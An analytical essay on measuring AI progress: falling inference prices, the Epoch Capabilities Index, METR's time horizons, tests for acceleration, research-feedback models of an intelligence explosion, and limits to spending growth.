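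To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host these models compete with one another and can't charge much more than their costs, so the prices mostly reflect technology. Gundlach and colleagues divided the rate at which these prices fell by the rate at which hardware prices fell, which left a factor of about 3 a year. They attribute this factor to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation. They estimated the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open ones, since closed models had larger profit margins for competition to reduce.

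If hardware contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year, in line with the measured chip trends, competition would account for the remaining factor of 1.2 to 2.4. Algorithms contributed the most, even at the top of that range. But the split assumes that open and closed models improve at the same technical pace. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, so the assumption is reasonable but hard to check.

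Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much faster decline, with the price per token for a given performance falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the gap to reasoning models, which write many more tokens per answer, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. The rate also depends heavily on the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This fits Epoch AI's later finding that prices fall fastest for new capabilities.

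Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Records on the other two measures, the index and task length, usually go to the best model at any price, so a buyer with a fixed budget sees slower progress than those records show.

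### Subsidies and training to the test

AI companies can lower their prices even if their costs don't fall. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors let AI companies run large losses, and suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included those losses.

Subsidies can explain part of the fall in prices, but only if they have grown. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices are lower but fall at the same rate. Suppose instead that companies charged their full costs at the start of a three-year period and a tenth of them at the end. The growing subsidy would then have cut prices by a factor of 10^(1/3), or 2.15, a year. Even under this extreme assumption, underlying costs would have fallen 6-fold a year, which is much faster than Moore's Law.

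Developers may also train models specifically for popular benchmarks, which the Epoch AI report calls "benchmark-maxxing". This exaggerates the fall in price if recent cheap models got more of this training than the older, expensive ones they match. The slower fall on game puzzles would fit this explanation, since developers more often train for mathematics, but it could have other causes. Hindustan Times judges that this training can't explain the whole result.

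Another reader, Mira, raised probably the most important objection for anyone buying AI to do work. Finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and these don't get cheaper at the same rate as the AI. Suppose a task needs $10 of AI and $10 of human checking. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI lowers the total from $20 to $10.77. A second 13-fold fall saves only another 71 cents.

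### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Prices only describe results that some model has already achieved. Tracking how good the best models are requires a scale that works for many years. A single benchmark rarely does, because nearly every model fails it at first and the best models all get close to full marks later. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index uses item response theory, a method that lets schools compare students who took different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

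score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model two units above it scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent.

Nobody knows the models' capabilities or the benchmarks' difficulties beforehand. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Although each definition depends on the other, a computer can look for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided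 that other models and tests link them.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than a model at 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius isn't 15 per cent hotter than 20.

Epoch AI fitted two lines to the models that set records on the index. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5's score of 138 in February 2025. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The fits include only 10 and 13 models, but the points lie close to the lines.

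The second line also predicted a record of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of about 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. A single model can't show that the trend has changed. Epoch AI had also just switched to the statistical method described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), and the switch moved scores by about 1 point on average.

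Small technical choices can matter more as models approach perfect scores. With α at 1, a model that scores 99 per cent is 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 99.9 per cent is 6.9 units above it. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the new index depends noticeably on the value chosen.

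A record score on the index also doesn't show that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the index's top two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit that everyone understands, the hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate:

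probability of success = σ(β × (log H − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the agent's running time, since an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. Version 1.1, from January 2026, added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. It gives a doubling about every four months (a factor of 8 a year) for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months (a factor of 16 a year) for those released in 2025 alone. The faster estimates use fewer models and a shorter period, so the exact rate is uncertain, but growth has clearly been faster than the original trend.

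METR has since nearly run out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By March 2026, AI Digest was reporting horizons of more than fourteen hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, calls even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks around and beyond that length, and it has few that long. By then it had also published no horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The measurements therefore don't show whether the horizon kept doubling at the same rate through 2026.

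A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do any eight-hour task. METR's professionals were new to each task, while an employee already knows the project and would often be faster. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizon lengths differ. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

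### A constant rate of failure

A half-and-half chance of success is too low for most uses. Ord's model, in which agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human working time, gives a simple way to estimate how much shorter the horizon becomes when a user needs more reliability. An agent's chance of getting through a whole task then decays like a radioactive substance, with the time horizon as the half-life:

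probability of success = 2^(−t/H)

Solving for t gives the length of task an agent can complete at any level of reliability.

| Reliability needed | Task length, as a share of the 50% horizon | With a 50% horizon of 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 14 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 4.5 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 1.2 minutes |

Every ratio in the second column is fixed, so the horizons at all levels of reliability double together. This agrees with METR's finding that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons show very similar trends. A user who needs 99 per cent reliability on a task has to wait about six doublings after the 50 per cent horizon reaches that task's length. That takes about two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and about three and a half years if it doubles every seven.

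The figures for 99 per cent and above are predictions of the model, not measurements. METR doesn't estimate them because doing so would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

METR's data also suggest that the failure rate isn't constant. GPT-5 passed all six attempts on around a third of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed all six on another third. Ord's formula gives it a success rate of 63 per cent on a 90-minute task and 40 per cent on a three-hour task. If every task of a given length were equally hard, GPT-5 would therefore pass all six attempts on at most about 6 per cent of these tasks, and fail all six on at most about 5 per cent. So tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI agent.

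Ord's formula may still describe the average over many tasks fairly well. But if the failure rate varies from task to task, average success falls faster on short tasks than the formula predicts, and more slowly on long ones. The horizons for 80 per cent reliability and above would then be shorter than those in the table. A buyer who can tell in advance which tasks the agent always gets right could benefit from this variation, because the agent is far more reliable on those tasks than it is on average.

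### The same progress on two charts

The time horizon seems to show explosive growth and the Epoch index steady gains, mostly because they use different scales. METR's equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log H in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR would get a nearly straight line if it plotted log H as a capability index, and Epoch AI would get a steep curve if it plotted the exponential of its index.

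A rough conversion follows from the two trends. The index rises 14 points a year, and at one doubling every four months the horizon doubles three times a year. One doubling is therefore worth about 4.7 points:

H = H₀ × 2^((C − C₀) / 4.7)

The table applies this to a model that starts with an index score of 150 and a horizon of two hours.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
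| Index | 150 | 164 | 178 |
| Horizon, hours | 2 | 16 | 128 |
| Doublings of the horizon since the start | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The index gains 14 points each year, while the horizon gains 14 hours in the first year and 112 in the second. Both rows contain the same information about progress.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, compares two measures of the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks apart. The horizon in hours more than doubled, so by that measure the step was larger than all earlier progress combined. On the Epoch index, the same step was 5 points, about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

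The conversion is only approximate. The time horizon doubled 2.6 times between GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes and fourteen hours, which should correspond to 12 points on the index, but the best score had risen by only about 9 points by early March 2026. For the earlier models, 6 points a year would mean the horizon doubled about every nine months, somewhat slower than METR's seven. Some disagreement is expected because the index covers many subjects and the horizon mainly covers software.

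### Testing for acceleration

A stronger claim than exponential growth is that the doubling time has shortened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar score from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so they judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each one to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that they weren't mistaking more frequent releases for faster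 progress.

On three of the four measures, the forecasts that allowed for acceleration did better than a single straight line. The best description was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test gives strong evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show whether it is still speeding up.

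WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line gave the best forecasts. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings developers have recently trained their models for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The rise of reasoning models also coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so the test can't separate the effects of these changes. Inference compute costs money, so some of the acceleration may come from higher spending on each answer.

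Using the logarithm of the horizon changes what counts as acceleration. A horizon that doubles every seven months is accelerating when measured in hours, but on a logarithmic scale it accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. Epoch AI's choice of the logarithm sets the stricter test, and it is sensible because it makes the horizon roughly comparable to the index.

### Why capability has no natural scale

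Altman's claim about linearly increasing intelligence assumed a scale with equal steps, like that of temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has such a scale. Better scores usually indicate better models, so the measures can rank models, but they don't show how much better one model is than another.

Test scores can suggest who is better at something without showing how much better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at the subject than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call the first person 50 per cent better. The chance of winning at chess is a clearer measure, but it has the same problem. The best chess programs would never lose to a person, yet few people would call them infinitely better.

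The apparently equal steps of the Epoch index come from the S-shaped curve in its equation. On that curve, a rise in score from 88 to 95 per cent counts as about the same gain in capability as a rise from 27 to 50. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. In practice, as the essay accepts, the choice of curve would change the details more than the general picture.

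Its more serious objection concerns the benchmarks. The index assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched, and without this assumption the data give only a ranking of the models. People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, the index could rise steadily during a real slowdown, and the equation would detect this only if the assumption about the curves were right. A change in how people build tests might also have bent the curves for both the index and the time horizon in 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

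This undermines some claims of exponential progress much more than others. It doesn't affect the fall in the price of a fixed score, because measuring that fall requires knowing only whether a model reached the score and what that cost, and stretching the capability scale changes neither. The rate of the fall still depends on the benchmark and score chosen, but for each choice it is a fact about prices, just as Moore's Law is a fact about chips.

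METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work on METR's tasks, is also growing exponentially. That doesn't mean capability doubles whenever the horizon does. A step from one hour to two may require more or less improvement than a step from eight hours to sixteen, and METR's data can't show which. The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a unit of capability. For the same reason, the straight line on the Epoch index doesn't show that capability grows linearly.

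Claims of acceleration fall in between. Gradual acceleration depends on the scale, because stretching the upper end of an axis can turn a straight line into a rising curve. An abrupt change of speed doesn't. Suppose the horizon is any smooth function f of the index, H = f(C). Then

growth of H = f′(C) × growth of C

C is the same just before and just after an abrupt change in its growth rate, so f′(C) is the same too. If the index suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, the horizon must also start to rise twice as fast at the same moment, whatever the function.

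Comparing when and by how much growth in the two measures sped up is one way to check whether they describe the same progress. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth of the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth of the time horizon by 40 per cent in October 2024. If the two were exactly the same quantity on different scales, the dates and sizes of these changes should match. The difference could be due to chance, since each series has so few record-setting models, or software tasks may have followed a somewhat different path from the wider set of benchmarks.

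## How the trends speed one another up

The three trends affect one another, but multiplying them at fixed rates assumes they don't. Better models earn more money, which pays for compute, and researchers use some of that compute to find better methods. AI systems now also do part of the research. If these effects are strong enough, progress could be faster than exponential. However, each advance tends to take more research than the last, as Bloom and colleagues measured for chips, and this works against the speedup.

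### From revenue to compute to experiments

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. This total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Training costs for leading language models have been rising 3.5-fold a year, so revenue has recently grown faster than the costs it has to help cover.

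The rise from 3.2 to 8 could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the total. It's also unclear from the figures how much of the revenue came from better models and how much from customers finding uses for the models they already had.

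The link from compute to algorithms runs through experiments. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and the tests need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling the labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast. A company would need 3.5 times as much labour to get the same result without adding compute.

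Those exponents are far from settled. Tadepalli's earlier paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published estimates range from cases where extra researchers are useless without extra compute to cases where either can largely replace the other. The difference matters because a company can put a better model to work on research as soon as it has one, but has to wait for new chips. Much of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress in which the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

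### A model of research effort

Economists often describe technical progress with the equation

dA/dt = d × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and d is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers rarely make twice as many discoveries. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

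g_A = d × R^λ × A^(−β)

One per cent more research effort raises this growth rate by λ per cent, and one per cent more technology lowers it by β per cent.

Suppose first that research effort grows at a constant rate g for outside reasons, for example because companies keep hiring. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

rate of change of log g_A = λg − βg_A

If technology is growing faster than λg/β, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows down. If it is growing more slowly, growth speeds up. Either way it settles at

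g_A = λg/β

This is an ordinary exponential, like Moore's Law, and it lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing. If effort levels off, g is zero and the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero.

Now suppose that the technology does the research. Let research effort be proportional to A^φ, where φ is the percentage increase in effort from one per cent better technology. With everything else fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λφ−β), so the outcome depends on the returns to research:

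r = λφ/β

If r is below one, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research effort the technology adds, and growth fades. If r is exactly one, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential with no extra people or chips. If r is above one, the technology adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth accelerates.

The table shows how long successive doublings of A take if the first takes a year. (A has no natural units, so we can choose them to make β equal to 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.)

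| Returns, r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With returns of 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 3.4 years, at which point the formula gives infinite technology. Some limit that the equation leaves out would slow growth before then.

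The two cases can also occur together. If the human workforce grows at rate g and better technology multiplies what each person gets done, then for r below one growth settles at

g_A = (λg/β) / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, technology grows twice as fast as it would without the feedback, but its growth rate stays constant. So a feedback loop can make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate, which is easy to overlook when someone reports that AI has sped up research.

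### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

In this model, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds that implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of inference compute does on the tasks it can do, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. An AI that does the same task better also counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli assumes that, within a task, a gain in quality is interchangeable with a saving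 in compute.

Efficiency can't sustain an acceleration alone, because the tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest. However many automated researchers there are, total research effort can't exceed

human effort / (share of tasks left to humans)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ describes how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most 5.9-fold. At 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving activities come to dominate the total cost.

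Improving capability alone can't sustain acceleration either. It spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding automated researchers, and a fixed workforce can't keep growth going when ideas get harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires returns above one for both capability and efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates both from past growth rates. For efficiency, the compute needed for a fixed task fell at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5), while research staff grew at 0.86 a year (a factor of 2.4), so the returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up.

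Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task but published only summary figures. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and credits 46 per cent of that growth to software. He assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow a power law, fitted to 96 of METR's tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

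| Condition | Estimated returns | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges based on published evidence. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on how he chose those ranges. A better-supported result is that efficiency is the weaker condition, as it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. When the simulations are ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, acceleration sustained itself in none of the slowest fifth and 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

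METR built its tasks to test models, and they may not represent the work researchers do. Real research probably includes more projects that take months, which would make the power law flatter and lower the returns to capability. But with the lowest exponent in Tadepalli's range and the other inputs unchanged, those returns would still be about 1.4.

A bigger limitation is that the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including it would probably make acceleration with a fixed stock of chips less likely. Other omissions make acceleration look less likely than it would otherwise. The model never allows AI to take over research completely, and it treats an AI that chose research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency.

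### Whether scale-dependent algorithms weaken the loop

Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 for efficiency pools four estimates. One of them, from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, is only 0.09 and counts just the gains that didn't depend on growing compute. Used alone, that estimate would put the returns to efficiency at about 0.1, and the loop would quickly fade.

One objection to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion is that they may credit research effort with gains that depended on growing compute. Forecasters usually estimate returns by dividing past growth in algorithmic efficiency by past growth in research effort. But training compute was also growing, and some methods save more at larger scale. In Davidson's made-up example, a new design saves a factor of 1.1 at the scale where researchers discover it and a factor of 4 once training runs are a thousand times larger. The historical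 record would show a gain of 4, but during a software explosion, with compute nearly constant, the gain would stay at 1.1.

Davidson accepts the objection in his November 2026 reply but argues that the correction is small if companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 operations. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5×10^25 operations, the improvement at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

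Even a one-year correction could push returns below one, though. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the continuous growth rate by about a quarter, and a reduction of only 7 per cent would bring Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 below one. Davidson mentions rumours that efficiency is improving 10-fold a year inside the companies. If that is right, returns would be about 2.7 on Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, and would still be 2 after a reduction of a quarter.

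These numbers show how sensitive the answer is, but they can't settle the dispute. Davidson invented his example, and Tadepalli relies mainly on the falling cost of running models, while the evidence for scale-dependence is about training them. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparison he describes, which they could make by training smaller models with their newest methods.

### Measured speed-ups at Anthropic

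Direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes mostly from inside AI companies. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders must therefore rely heavily on METR's judgement.

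METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

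The result depends on which models METR counts. When it included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's early scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Before METR added unreleased models, the estimate was about 1.7, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The size of any gradual acceleration also depends on the index's arbitrary scale.

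According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply start to increase its training compute faster, which would have been an obvious explanation for the acceleration. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote on X that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

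Tadepalli thinks 80 per cent is too high because it overlooks the compute used for experiments, which is separate from the compute used to train the final models. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more R&D compute. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 shows why: doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but labour supplies only 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The argument depends on how much Anthropic expanded its R&D compute. The argument also changes what the speed-up implies, because the part that comes from buying chips couldn't continue in an explosion with a fixed stock of them.

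Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model give much higher estimates. In polls and interviews, they estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If that means 12 times the labour, progress would be 3.9 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula, even with no extra compute. METR's estimate is about half that.

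One likely reason for the gap is that AI speeds up some parts of the job much more than others. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding does little for research when other work is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and each project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double output.

METR's assessment quickly changed some prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI from METR's numbers. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in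 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it.

Much of that change comes from the faster recent rate of progress rather than the feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues also extended that rate without further acceleration and still got a date before the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation speeds up research further, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. It gave a later date when they also required a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May. The loop therefore brings the forecast forward by some months.

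A speed-up of 1.7 also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In the formula for a growing workforce, returns of just 0.41 produce a constant speed-up of 1.7. It matters more whether the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve. The employees' latest estimates suggest that it does, but self-reports are weak evidence. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months. It adds in the German version of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that it is not confident in the current one.

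### Why chip design did not run away

Chipmakers had a similar feedback loop. Engineers use software to lay out, simulate and check new chips, and that software runs on computers built from earlier chips. After 1975 the doubling time for components on a chip stayed at about two years for decades and then lengthened, although Kurzweil expected this sort of feedback to make progress accelerate.

In the research-effort model, if returns (r) were below one, computer-aided design would have raised the growth rate of chip technology without making growth accelerate. The size of that increase can't be determined from the trend alone. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort grew by about 6.7 per cent a year and transistor counts by 35 per cent, or about 5 per cent for each per cent of growth in effort. That ratio equals (λ/β)/(1 − r), so it fits a λ/β of 5.2 with no feedback or a λ/β of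 2.6 with returns of 0.5. It doesn't fit returns of one or more, because growth would then have sped up as research effort rose 18-fold.

One plausible reason the returns stayed low is the limit that Tadepalli describes for efficiency without capability. Software became far faster at the tasks it could do, such as placing components and checking circuits, but a new generation of chips also needed new materials, machines and factories. People had to develop these through physical experiments, and faster computers could help with only parts of that work.

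The other reason is that the design work grew along with the chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at least doubles the work of placing and checking them, so a computer twice as fast may still take as long to finish the job. Much of the improvement in computing would then have gone into keeping design possible instead of making it quicker.

AI research differs from chip design most clearly in the first respect. Chip-design software stayed within a fairly narrow set of tasks, while AI models keep taking over new kinds of work, and Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for capability reflects how fast that has been happening. The second problem is more similar in the two fields. Methods that work on small AI models don't always work on large ones, so as the best models grow, researchers need larger and more expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works.

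## What happens to the forecast when one trend slows

Rising spending accounts for nearly half of the growth in effective compute, and it has a clearer limit than hardware or algorithms. Training costs for leading models have grown 3.5-fold a year, while the US economy grows by a few per cent. If both trends continued, a single company would eventually spend more on one model than the country produces in a year.

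### How long spending can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion at about 3 per cent of US GDP, so 1 per cent is about $330 billion. Cotra's Bio Anchors model used 1 per cent as the most that a developer would spend on one training run. Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, cost about $500 million in mid-2025. With growth of 3.5-fold a year, the time from there to the limit is

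log(330 / 0.5) / log 3.5 = 5.2 years

which ends in the autumn of 2030. The exact limit matters little, since allowing 3 per cent of GDP instead of 1 adds less than a year.

Companies will probably reach the limit sooner, because the final training run is only a small part of their compute bill, which also covers experiments and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. At these rates, each company's total compute bill would pass 1 per cent of US GDP in early 2028, more than two years before the cost of a single training run does.

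The industry as a whole has even less room to increase spending. Capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, it would exceed a third of US GDP in two years. At the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, it has been growing by about 70 per cent a year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, then $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. So Wall Street expects growth to nearly stop after 2027, but its forecasts have a poor record. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their estimate for that year from about $485 billion to $730 billion, as The Next Web (2026) reports.

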